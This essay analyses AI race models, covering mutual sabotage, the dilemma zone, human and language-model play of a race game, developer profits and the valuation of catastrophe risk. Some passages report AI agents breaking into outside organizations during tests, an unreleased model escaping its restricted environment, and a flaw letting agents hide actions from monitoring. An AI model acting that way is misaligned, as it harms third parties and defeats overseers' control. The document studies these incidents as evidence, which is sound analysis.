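The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can only change speed, whereas states can also attack each other. Root extends his one-off game of mutual sabotage by adding repeated play, preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring. Each addition strengthens the incentives to compete and makes the situation less stable.

Repeated play is a surprising item on that list, because repetition sustains truces in the other models. Those truces rely on a threat to race later, which is weak if a single breakthrough or strike could leave the other side unable to respond.

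Root's last model adds risks that accumulate over time, including misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology to others. He finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, all the danger comes from the leading firm and disappears once safety catches up. If dangerous systems spread to many actors, the danger could continue after both leaders had slowed down. Two rivals could then share an interest in limiting everyone else's access, even if neither trusted the other enough to stop racing.

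### Near and distant prizes

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents an older model in which the time it takes to reach the prize is central. Two developers compete over W development rounds. In each round a developer plays SAFE, which costs 1, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and is 1.5 times as fast. The two share a benefit of 4 each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000. A developer that always plays UNSAFE risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. If inspectors catch unsafe work, the developer earns nothing that round.

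The model simulates a population of 100 players who race in pairs. Players tend to copy whoever is earning more, with occasional errors, so the model doesn't assume that developers calculate expected values. A behavior spreads if it does better on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. In the basic model's notation, this means setting b, the probability that the rival races, to one half.

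Suppose first that the prize is only 100 rounds away. It is then worth 100 per round to a safe winner and 150 to an unsafe winner, who finishes sooner, so the benefits of each round hardly matter. If the risk of a setback is p, the average payoffs per round are roughly:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 150(1 − p) | 75(1 − p) |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if 50 is more than 75(1 − p), or p is above 33 percent. But safety spreads only if 50 is more than 225(1 − p), or p is above 78 percent. For a general speed s, the thresholds are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where unsafe development takes over although everyone would earn more if all were safe. They recommend regulation there. The zone is wider with more than two teams, because the chance that at least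 one of them is unsafe is greater.

With these payoffs, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma when p is between 33 and 67 percent and a stag hunt when it is above 67 percent. Between 67 and 78 percent, a safe developer has no reason to switch to unsafe play if its rival is also safe, but imitation still leads the population to unsafe play.

If the prize is instead a million rounds away, it is worth only about 0.01 per round, so the developers compete for the ordinary benefits. If inspectors catch half of all unsafe work, two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 1.5(1 − p), so mutual safety is again better when p is above 33 percent. But a safe developer now earns 1.8 against an unsafe rival, because it takes the whole market whenever inspectors catch the rival. Against an even mix of rivals, safe developers average 1.4 and unsafe ones at most 1.35, so safety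 spreads at every level of risk. When p is below 33 percent, developers are therefore more cautious than is good for them, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should then encourage risk-taking.

That advice depends on defining welfare as the developers' average payoff. The analysis also covers setbacks shared among the participants, but it leaves out everyone else. A technology that earns its developers money while harming its users could fall in the range where the model favors more risk.

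The result for a near prize also depends on measuring payoffs per round. That measure makes sense for a firm that will go on to another race, but superintelligence may be won only once. If we compare the total value of the prize instead, two safe developers expect 5,000 each and two unsafe ones expect 5,000(1 − p) each. Mutual safety is then better at any positive risk, so the range in which a faster, riskier race benefits both developers disappears.

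Real developers don't all compete equally with one another. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, run the same race on networks. When a few developers have many rivals and most have few, unsafe play is much less common, whether the prize is near or distant. Giving every developer the same small number of rivals makes almost no difference. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by focusing on a minority of its members. But their simulations have at least 100 players, so it isn't clear that the result would hold for a handful of leading AI companies.

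### How people played the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned a version of this model into a game for paid volunteers. Two players, each representing a company, choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time in every round. Safe moves a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earns more in that round, 2.4 rather than 1 against a safe rival and 2 rather than 0.6 against an unsafe one. The game lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it averages nine rounds.

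The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players split them. A winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Losers face no setback.

The main analysis covers 338 people: 97 at the 10 percent cap, 105 at 60 percent and 136 at 90 percent. The table compares their choices from the second round onward with the payoffs the rules imply for a game of average length. The equilibria are for a simplified game with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, starting safe and then copying the rival, and starting unsafe and then copying the rival.

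| Cap on setback risk | Payoff if both are always safe | Payoff if both are always unsafe | Equilibrium play | Observed unsafe choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 61 | Unsafe | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | Unsafe | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | Safe | 56.4% |

The players' choices matched expected value poorly. Raising the cap from 60 to 90 percent cuts the payoff from mutual unsafe play by three quarters and reverses the equilibrium, yet the rate of unsafe choices hardly changed. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at the higher cap, but the data didn't support this. A player's willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict unsafe play either.

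Some of the unsafe choices at 90 percent were still reasonable. In a nine-round game, one unsafe move against a rival that is always safe wins the whole prize and carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback. The experiment shows that people respond far less to the size of the danger than the equilibrium predicts, but it doesn't show that they ignore danger.

The 10 percent group did play Unsafe more often, although one caption in the paper reverses the direction. The comparison is weak because the researchers added this group later and its participants were 69 percent South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. With controls for nationality and other traits, the effect of the cap was no longer statistically significant.

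The best predictor of unsafe play was the rival's previous move. A player's odds of playing Unsafe roughly doubled after the rival had done so in the round before. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. Being behind predicted more unsafe play only after both players had played safe, and this effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these tests in advance, and they caution against reading the results as cause and effect.

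The stakes also limit what the game can show about AI policy. The prize was worth £2, and a setback cost the winner a few pounds at most and left the rival unharmed. In the basic model, a catastrophe hits both sides whoever causes it. In the experiment, a player who faces a constantly unsafe rival at the 90 percent cap can even gain by falling half a step behind, because losers keep their earnings. A developer couldn't escape a global catastrophe by falling behind. The results can suggest that people respond to a reckless rival by being reckless themselves, but they aren't evidence of how leaders would weigh a chance of extinction.

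### How language models played it

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had AI language models play the same game against copies of themselves. They compared 60 player records from each of seven models with 340 human records. Most of the models were small, cheap versions, such as GPT-5-nano. The table shows how often each played Unsafe in the first five rounds, averaged over the three caps. It omits Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, whose rate fell between those of the other two Gemini models.

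| Player | Unsafe choices |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The averages hide very different responses to risk. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time at the 10 percent cap and almost never at 90 percent. This matches an evolutionary simulation of the game, where the rates are 99.2, 98.0 and 1.9 percent at the 10, 60 and 90 percent caps. Opus 5 probably differs from the simulation at 60 percent. If the games were spread evenly over the caps, its average of 33 percent unsafe play means that it was mostly safe there too. This is the best policy for the pair, since mutual safety yields 59 at that cap and mutual unsafe play yields 27, but a selfish player could exploit it. Two copies of one model may settle on such a policy more easily than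 two strangers would.

A sensible-looking choice doesn't prove that the model calculated the payoffs. Pham and colleagues tested this by asking 685 questions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 16.7 percent of the time. They didn't report the same test for Opus 5 or the other six, so it's unclear whether those models calculated the payoffs.

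How the researchers described the game also mattered. Qwen never played Unsafe when the story was about a technology race, at any of the three caps, but did so up to a third of the time when other stories described the same rules. Among the models tested with a description of the company's executive, changing the executive from very cautious to very risk-seeking had a much larger effect, raising unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points depending on the model. If a government asked such a model whether to race, the answer could reflect much of the attitude to risk that the government had written into the question.

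## Profits and harms of the systems already deployed

Players in the race experiment earned points in every round, regardless of who won the final prize. Similarly, AI developers earn money and their systems do damage in the meantime, whether or not anyone ever builds superintelligence. In RAND's repeated model, such interim returns could shift the choice in either direction. The basic model leaves them out, and adding them shows how large they have to be before q, the probability of superintelligence, affects the choice.

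### Near-term gains in the basic model

Let n be the net near-term gain from racing instead of pausing, which is negative if the near-term harm outweighs the profit. A side that races gets n whether or not superintelligence arrives, so n is added to the payoffs from racing alone and from mutual racing. The payoffs from pausing do not change. The results below follow from this addition and do not come from a published paper.

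If W = L = 1, D = 9 and d = 0.2, as before, and each racer gains 0.1, then racing alone is worth 0.1 − q, mutual racing is worth 0.1 − 1.8q, and pausing alone is worth −2.6q. Mutual pausing is still worth 0.

| d = 0.2, n = 0.1 | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| q = 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −1.3 | Stag hunt |
| q = 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.044 | −0.208 | Prisoner's dilemma |
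| q = 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.028 | −0.104 | Deadlock |

The game is a stag hunt if q is above 0.1. Between about 0.056 and 0.1 it is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by racing while the other pauses, although both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. Below 0.056, the near-term gain is larger than the expected loss from a mutual race, so the game is a deadlock and the two sides have nothing to negotiate. Two governments can therefore agree on how dangerous superintelligence would be and still disagree about a treaty, if one thinks superintelligence is 50 percent likely and the other thinks it is 4 percent likely.

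Near-term harm has the opposite effect. Suppose d is 0.05, which made the basic model a prisoner's dilemma at every value of q, and n is −0.1. Racing alone is then worth 0.5q − 0.1, so if the rival pauses, racing is better than pausing only when q is above 0.2. If the rival races, racing is better when q is above about 0.105. Between those two values the game is a stag hunt, and below about 0.105 each side does best to pause whatever the other does.

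The threshold for d changes too. Racing stops being the best reply to a pause at

d = (W + n/q)/(W + D).

With near-term gains of n = 0.1, the old threshold of 10 percent rises to 11 percent if superintelligence is certain (q = 1), 12 percent if q = 0.5 and 20 percent if q = 0.1. Near-term gains also make a side more willing to race when it is unsure whether its rival will. At d = 0.2 without these gains, racing was the better choice only if b, the probability that the rival races, was above 0.56. With n = 0.1 and q = 0.5, b only has to be above 0.44.

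A gain of 0.1 is a tenth of the value of a safe win, which is a lot if a safe win means centuries of prosperity. Someone who thinks on that scale might put n at 0.001, in which case the game at d = 0.2 remains a stag hunt unless q falls below 0.1 percent. Near-term profits determine the decision mainly for people who doubt that superintelligence is coming or expect only a modest prize from it. Many executives and finance ministers are probably among them.

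### What a developer gains by not pausing

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. According to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), it had revenue of $33.24 billion in the nine months to the end of September, about thirteen times that of a year earlier, and a net loss of $104 billion.

*Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Much of the loss came from convertible notes, whose cost on paper rose as the company became more valuable. In the second quarter, however, Anthropic had an operating profit of about $1 billion, or 8 percent of revenue (The Tribune, *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*, 2026). Neither the net loss nor the operating profit is n.

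Revenue overstates n because a company that pauses can keep selling its existing models and loses only the sales that newer models would have brought in. Anthropic's revenue grew from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to about $17 billion in the third. If a pause had delayed all of that growth by six weeks, third-quarter revenue would have been about $14.3 billion. The difference of $2.7 billion is a rough upper estimate of the lost revenue, because some of the growth surely came from new customers for existing models. The lost profit would be smaller still, because the company would have saved some of the cost of serving those customers.

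Anthropic's spending commitments would make a long pause more expensive. Mint puts its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing. Unless Anthropic can cancel or resell that capacity, it has to pay for it whether it races or pauses. These commitments therefore make n larger.

Investors may not mind a short delay. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would put off training its next model by at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9 percent that day. One day's trading is weak evidence, particularly for a company that had been public for less than two weeks, but it counts against the idea that shareholders punish every delay.

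### Who pays for the harm

Much of the harm from deployed AI systems falls on people who never bought anything from the developers that collect the revenue. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed that their own models had broken into outside organizations during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic and Google each reported three victims.

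The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. This figure comes from OpenAI and counts notifications, so it may include failed attempts, and it doesn't measure the harm to each organization. According to KTVU, AI agents tried to break into a Canadian government website, and the research lab Transluce found that their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

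Intrusions are only one kind of harm. If employers give AI the work they once gave to young recruits, those recruits lose income. A developer's accounts don't include that loss, or the benefit to customers who may gain far more from a product than they pay for it.

Suppose a developer gains 0.1 by racing, its customers gain 0.05 beyond what they pay, and everyone else loses 0.25. The developer's n is then 0.1 and society's is −0.1. At d = 0.05, racing alone is worth 0.5q + 0.1 to the developer, which is positive at every value of q, and 0.5q − 0.1 to society, which is negative when q is below 0.2. If superintelligence has a 50% chance, both benefit from racing in expectation, but at 10% the developer still benefits while society loses.

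This example assumes that the developer cares about a catastrophe as much as society does. If the developer counts a catastrophe only as the end of its profits, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models do, it will disagree with society more often. Society's n could also be larger than the developer's, if customers gain enough. We have fairly good figures for revenue but poor ones for almost everything else in society's n, so even its sign is open to dispute. A government that uses a company's revenue to measure society's n will probably overestimate it where harm to outsiders is large and underestimate it where customers gain most.

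### Profits that pay for the race

So far n has been a separate sum added to the payoffs. In practice developers spend much of what they earn on building more capable systems, so near-term profits can also raise q.

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, model the AGI race as an all-pay contest, where every team pays for its research but only the winner collects the prize. A team working alone that invests x finds AGI with probability ax/(h + x), where a is the highest chance that its technology allows and h (b in the paper) is the difficulty of the research. Teams want to maximize their chance of success, so they invest as much as they can without expecting a loss. Only the team with the best combination of technology and costs enters the race.

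The model then adds an intermediate prize, a product that falls short of AGI but still has commercial value. Suppose AGI is worth 1, a is 0.5, h is 1 and each unit of investment costs 0.2. With no intermediate prize, the team invests 1.5 and has a 30 percent chance of finding AGI. If the same research could instead produce a lesser system worth 0.4, with a chance of at most 50 percent, the team can expect more income. It therefore invests 2.5, and its chance of finding AGI rises to about 36 percent.

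The formula that Naudé and Dimitri print for this last figure gives 50 percent, which no finite investment could reach with this technology. They seem to have confused the chance of finding AGI with the expected value of both prizes together. The direction of their result is still right, and it doesn't depend on teams spending everything they can, because a team that maximized profit would also raise its investment, from 0.58 to 0.87.

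In the basic model at d = 0.2, racing alone is worth −q. Raising q from 30 to 36 percent therefore lowers that value by about 0.06, even if the lesser product does no harm of its own. A regulator that looks only at the product's direct effects would miss this loss.

Naudé and Dimitri suggest that governments should offer intermediate prizes, for example by buying advanced systems that fall short of AGI. They expect larger investments to improve research quality and keep the number of teams small. Their model doesn't include safety, so it doesn't support the hope that more spending makes AGI friendlier. They acknowledge that an intermediate prize makes AGI more likely and public control more urgent.

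They also propose taxing AGI, with higher rates for less friendly AGI. In the example without an intermediate prize, a 60 percent tax is enough to stop the team from investing. If a lesser product offers an intermediate prize that the government doesn't tax, the team still invests 1 and has a 25 percent chance of finding AGI. A policy that removes only the final prize may therefore fail to stop developers with profitable products.

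### Present failures as evidence about d

When an AI system breaks into a company it was not supposed to access, the damage is part of n. The incident may also be evidence about how hard a much more capable system will be to control, and therefore about d.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent if alignment (getting an AI system to do what its makers intend) is hard and 2 percent if it is easy. Someone who thinks alignment is 25 percent likely to be hard should put d, the overall chance of catastrophe, at 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.09. This is just below the basic model's threshold of 0.1, so racing is the best reply to a pause.

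Now suppose a series of incidents occurs that was three times more likely if alignment is hard than if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the odds that alignment is hard go from 1 to 3 to 3 to 3, a probability of 50 percent. The new estimate of d is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.16, which is above the threshold, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The table gives the result for other strengths of evidence, with q = 1 and n = 0.

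| How many times likelier incidents are if alignment is hard | Chance that alignment is hard | d | Value of racing alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.2 | 29% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.16 | −0.60 |
| 10 | 77% | 0.24 | −1.35 |

Very weak evidence is enough here because the starting estimate is close to the threshold. Someone who initially put the chance that alignment is hard at 5 percent would end at 14 percent, and their d would rise only from 0.034 to 0.058. Incidents are most likely to change the minds of people who were nearly undecided.

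Near-term profits make the evidence less decisive. If n is 0.1 and d rises to 0.16, pausing is the better response to a rival's pause only if q is above one in six. A developer that gives superintelligence a 10 percent chance could therefore accept the full increase in d and still continue for the near-term profits.

The same reasoning requires people who raise d after serious incidents to lower it after a year without any. Suppose the probability of serious incidents in a given year is 90 percent if alignment is hard and 30 percent if it is easy. After a year without any, the probability that alignment is hard falls from 25 to about 5 percent, and d falls to about 0.03.

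### Why the inference may fail

The main difficulty is estimating how much more likely an incident would be if alignment is hard than if it is easy. Meta blamed its model's intrusion on a misconfiguration during a cybersecurity test that gave the model internet access. A model that is told to attack a practice target and reaches a real one by accident may be doing what it was asked to do. If such accidents are equally likely whether alignment is easy or hard, they are evidence of how carefully companies run their tests, but not of how hard alignment is.

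Treating each incident as separate evidence is also a mistake. Five independent incidents, each three times as likely if alignment is hard, would raise the probability that it is hard from 25 to 99 percent. But several of the 2026 incidents happened in the same kind of test, and companies found some of them only by searching old records. KTVU reports that Anthropic found its three by reviewing 141,000 test runs, and that Google disclosed its intrusions after *The Wall Street Journal* made inquiries. An increase in disclosures can therefore result from more searching. Three victims in 141,000 runs also suggests that the failure is rare, though some runs may have given the model no chance to reach an outside system.

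The failures of today's systems may be a poor guide to how superintelligence would fail. More capable systems might understand instructions better and make fewer of these mistakes. They might also be better at hiding what they do, in which case people would detect fewer incidents even as the danger grew. A year with few or no detected incidents would then be much weaker evidence of safety than the calculation above assumes.

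Developers also learn from incidents how to prevent the next one. If the incidents have raised d to 0.16, repairs that remove more than about 38 percent of the danger bring d back below 0.1. During a pause in September 2026, OpenAI set teams of agents to look for ways out of its restricted research systems. The agents found several, and OpenAI patched software and tightened its networks and monitoring, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

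It isn't clear how much such repairs reduce d. The Straits Times reports that two safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had fixed every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. The repairs also improve containment more than alignment, and containment helps less if a superintelligence could find flaws that today's agents can't.

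In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the idea of a fixed d. He writes that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers build and test their systems, and is not the roll of "grim cosmic dice" that people used to imagine. He thinks the right choices can make it very small. On this view, incidents are mostly evidence about the developers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts his view more than he argues for it, and that he has to believe it because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems.

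The incidents count somewhat against Amodei's view. Similar failures at four companies with different practices, including one that presents itself as especially careful, suggest that ordinary care was not enough. But the incidents also fit a version of his view in which every company had been moving too fast to be careful, which is close to what he now says about the industry.

Finally, a break-in by an agent at a well-defended company is evidence of capability, so an incident may raise q as well as d. In the example with d = 0.2 and n = 0.1, raising q from 0.08 to 0.15 turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, even if the incident provides no evidence about alignment.

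### Did the warning shots slow anyone down?

Tan uses the term "warning shot" for a limited disaster that might frighten the world into caution, such as a market crash caused by a trading agent. He predicts that one would not slow the race by itself, because it would raise people's estimate of D, which cancels out of his model. It might even speed up the race if each side believes it is the safer one. Tan makes an exception for a disaster severe enough to lead to liability for unsafe deployment or an agreement to share the prize.

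This argument is about the size of a catastrophe, whereas the incidents of 2026 were mainly evidence about its probability, d, which doesn't cancel completely. If deploying costs 0.2, raising d from 0.09 to 0.16 lifts Tan's preemption threshold (the prize above which leading beats following) from 0.22 to 0.24. That change is small, but it applies to a player who is certain that its rival will deploy. The incidents matter much more to a player who isn't certain. With a prize of 1 and D = 9, deploying is better than waiting if b, the player's estimate of the probability that its rival will deploy, is above 0.12 before the incidents and above 0.56 after them. A developer that thought its rival 40 percent likely to deploy would have deployed before the incidents and should wait now.

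Developers did stop several times. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its restricted environment. In September OpenAI paused again when a research model gained limited access to the internet. Later that month it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns.

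On November 30 Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to at least January. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also describes a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses any model that advances the frontier to help develop more capable ones. Anthropic has acknowledged that slowing down loses it ground to competitors.

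If Tan predicted that developers would carry on as before, he was wrong, but OpenAI's pauses fit his model better than they seem to. The September pause lasted 11 days, and OpenAI used it to repair its defenses before resuming training on October 1. A developer that pauses briefly for repairs is still racing. A company whose agents break into other businesses also risks lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. Those costs fall on the company alone, so they don't cancel out, and they could explain the pauses even if OpenAI had no fear of a global catastrophe.

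Anthropic's delay is harder for Tan to explain. Amodei says no incident prompted it. ABC News reports his view that six weeks is substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that was certain its rival was about to deploy something decisive would not give up that much time. Either Anthropic thinks a rival is unlikely to do so in the next few months, or it doesn't expect a lead of a few weeks to decide the race. Either belief would contradict the assumptions that make D cancel.

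The delay is also limited. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues and will make up for some of the lost time. Weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that speed, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it did at the old pace.

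Amodei opposes a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This is Tan's reasoning about rivals, applied to a longer pause. In October, Mowshowitz took Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that the company would not slow down alone, as he wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The November delay went further than he expected, but it does not refute him, because at worst it would leave Anthropic close behind its competitors.

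Hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. In a stag hunt, such a reply could lower each side's estimate of b, though a proposal requires giving up much less than a delay does. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. If Anthropic extended it while a competitor was releasing a better model, that would be much stronger evidence against Tan than any pause so far. It still wouldn't test his claim about the United States and China, because none of these pauses was a government's decision.

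### Harms that add up to a catastrophe

The calculations so far treat present harms and catastrophe as separate, but some people think the harms could help cause a catastrophe. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions and people's trust in them, until society collapses under a shock it would once have survived. Cyberattacks, manipulation and economic upheaval could all contribute without any of them being disastrous alone.

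An accumulative catastrophe doesn't require superintelligence, so its probability shouldn't be multiplied by q. Suppose d is 0.05 and q is 0.1, so that racing alone is worth 0.05. Suppose also that if superintelligence doesn't arrive, the extra harm from racing has a 0.4 percent chance of ending in a collapse as bad as D. That lowers the value of racing alone by 0.9 × 0.004 × 9, or about 0.032, to about 0.018. If q is 0.05, racing alone is worth −0.009. So the more someone who fears gradual collapse doubts superintelligence, the more reason they have to pause, whereas a skeptic with a positive n should conclude the opposite.

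A second racer probably adds to this danger, because two companies releasing careless products do more damage than one, even if the decisive kind of danger depends only on the first superintelligence. If each racer adds its own 0.4 percent, pausing becomes the best response even to a racing rival once q falls below about 0.04.

Gradual collapse is easy to count twice because many people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe don't say whether they include it. In the example with q = 0.1, superintelligence contributes 0.5 percentage points and gradual collapse 0.36, for a total of 0.86 percent. An analyst who used that total as the risk of catastrophe and then subtracted another 0.032 for gradual collapse would value racing alone at −0.015 and choose to pause, when the correct value is 0.018. Dividing the future into four cases that can't overlap avoids the mistake: superintelligence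 arrives and is safe, it arrives and causes a catastrophe, it doesn't arrive and society collapses, or it doesn't arrive and society survives.

One incident can affect several terms in the calculation without being counted twice. An intrusion can be a reason to expect more intrusions, which lowers n, and to think alignment is hard, which raises d. These are different future losses, so both belong in the calculation. The damage the intrusion has already done belongs in neither n nor d, because pausing can't undo it.

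## Weighing present harms against a possible catastrophe

In the basic model, the near-term harm from racing is 0.1 and the loss from catastrophe is 9, so catastrophe counts as 90 times as bad as the harm. Choosing this ratio between two kinds of damage is a moral judgment.

Many decisions don't require weighing present harms against a possible catastrophe. Suppose a rule makes developers contain their agents properly during tests. It costs companies $1 billion, prevents $2 billion of damage from break-ins, and may also make a catastrophe less likely. The prevented damage alone justifies the rule, so a government can adopt it without deciding how bad extinction would be, or even whether superintelligence is possible.

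An exchange rate is necessary when the two dangers compete for the same resources. An agency with 100 inspectors must choose how many will check hiring software for discrimination and how many will test new models for dangerous capabilities. An exchange rate is also necessary when delay gives up benefits. Slowing AI down might reduce both kinds of harm but also postpone medical advances that would have saved lives.

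### How much one decision changes the risk

The value of a decision depends on how much it changes the risk, so a large risk doesn't justify a large expense by itself. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent and nothing can change it, money spent on prevention is wasted. But halving a risk of only 0.1 percent would save, in expectation, about 4 million of the 8 billion people now alive.

If a rival may keep racing, a pause can reduce the chance of catastrophe by much less than the full risk. In the basic model, one side's pause prevents a catastrophe only if the other side pauses too, so it lowers the chance of catastrophe by (1 − b)qd. If q is 0.5 and d is 0.2, that chance is 10 percent whenever either side races. If one side thinks its rival is 90 percent likely to race, it can expect a pause to lower the chance by only 1 percentage point, while a treaty that stopped both sides would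 lower it by 10. The risk is therefore a much better argument for a treaty than for pausing alone.

### Counting future generations

The argument that gives catastrophe the most weight has four premises:

1. If humanity survives, an enormous number of people will probably live in the future.
2. Their lives will be good on average.
3. Other things being equal, it is better if more good lives are lived.
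4. Something we can do now would make extinction less likely.

Anyone who accepts these premises and maximizes expected value should tolerate very large present harms in exchange for tiny reductions in extinction risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom quotes a 2013 estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that lowering this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. This implies that at least 10 quadrillion lives are at stake, so preventing a million deaths this year is worth no more than lowering the risk by a hundred-millionth of a percentage point. Haggstrom wrote in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking the estimate literally.

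In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley want governments to do more about catastrophes but think this argument would justify too much. Many people reject the third premise. A government that accepted it would have reason to pay researchers large salaries to stay out of slightly dangerous fields, or to build underground colonies permanently cut off from everyone else. It would also have reason to cut pensions and medical care to pay for these measures. Shulman and Thornley expect voters to vote out any government that did this.

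### Counting only people alive now

Their alternative begins with what people will pay to make their own deaths less likely. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $11.8 million to save one life in expectation. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use it to decide whether safety rules are worth their cost.

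Shulman and Thornley assess a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The package would therefore save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.

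Shulman and Thornley value those lives at $7 million each, the lowest official figure they use, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They then discount that total by 7 percent a year for ten years, as if the whole benefit came at the end, which leaves $646 billion. The package passes the test even though the calculation excludes foreigners. About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive today, and their share alone, $517 billion, exceeds the package's cost.

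The calculation depends much more on the 0.1-point reduction than on the size of the risk. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, Shulman and Thornley put the risk of catastrophe from these three sources at 1.85 percent over the next decade. They support the reduction with a thought experiment. They ask readers to imagine all the ways the world might be, given what we know, and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them.

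Most of the money would also go to work on pandemics. AI safety and governance would receive at most $10 billion, so the result for the whole package doesn't show that the AI part is worthwhile. With the same cautious values, spending $10 billion is justified if it lowers the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. That seems a modest requirement, but the money would pay for research and new institutions, and a pause in AI development could cost far more.

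In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what share of national income would be worth spending on AI safety. He notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. In his model, a society faces one possible extinction event at the end of a period and chooses how much to spend beforehand to make it less likely.

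His baseline is a 1 percent risk after ten years, half of which no amount of spending can remove. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. He values a life at $10 million, or about 180 times annual consumption per person, and gives no weight to future generations. The table shows the best level of spending at the baseline and after changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Share of GDP to spend each year |
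| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The risk comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

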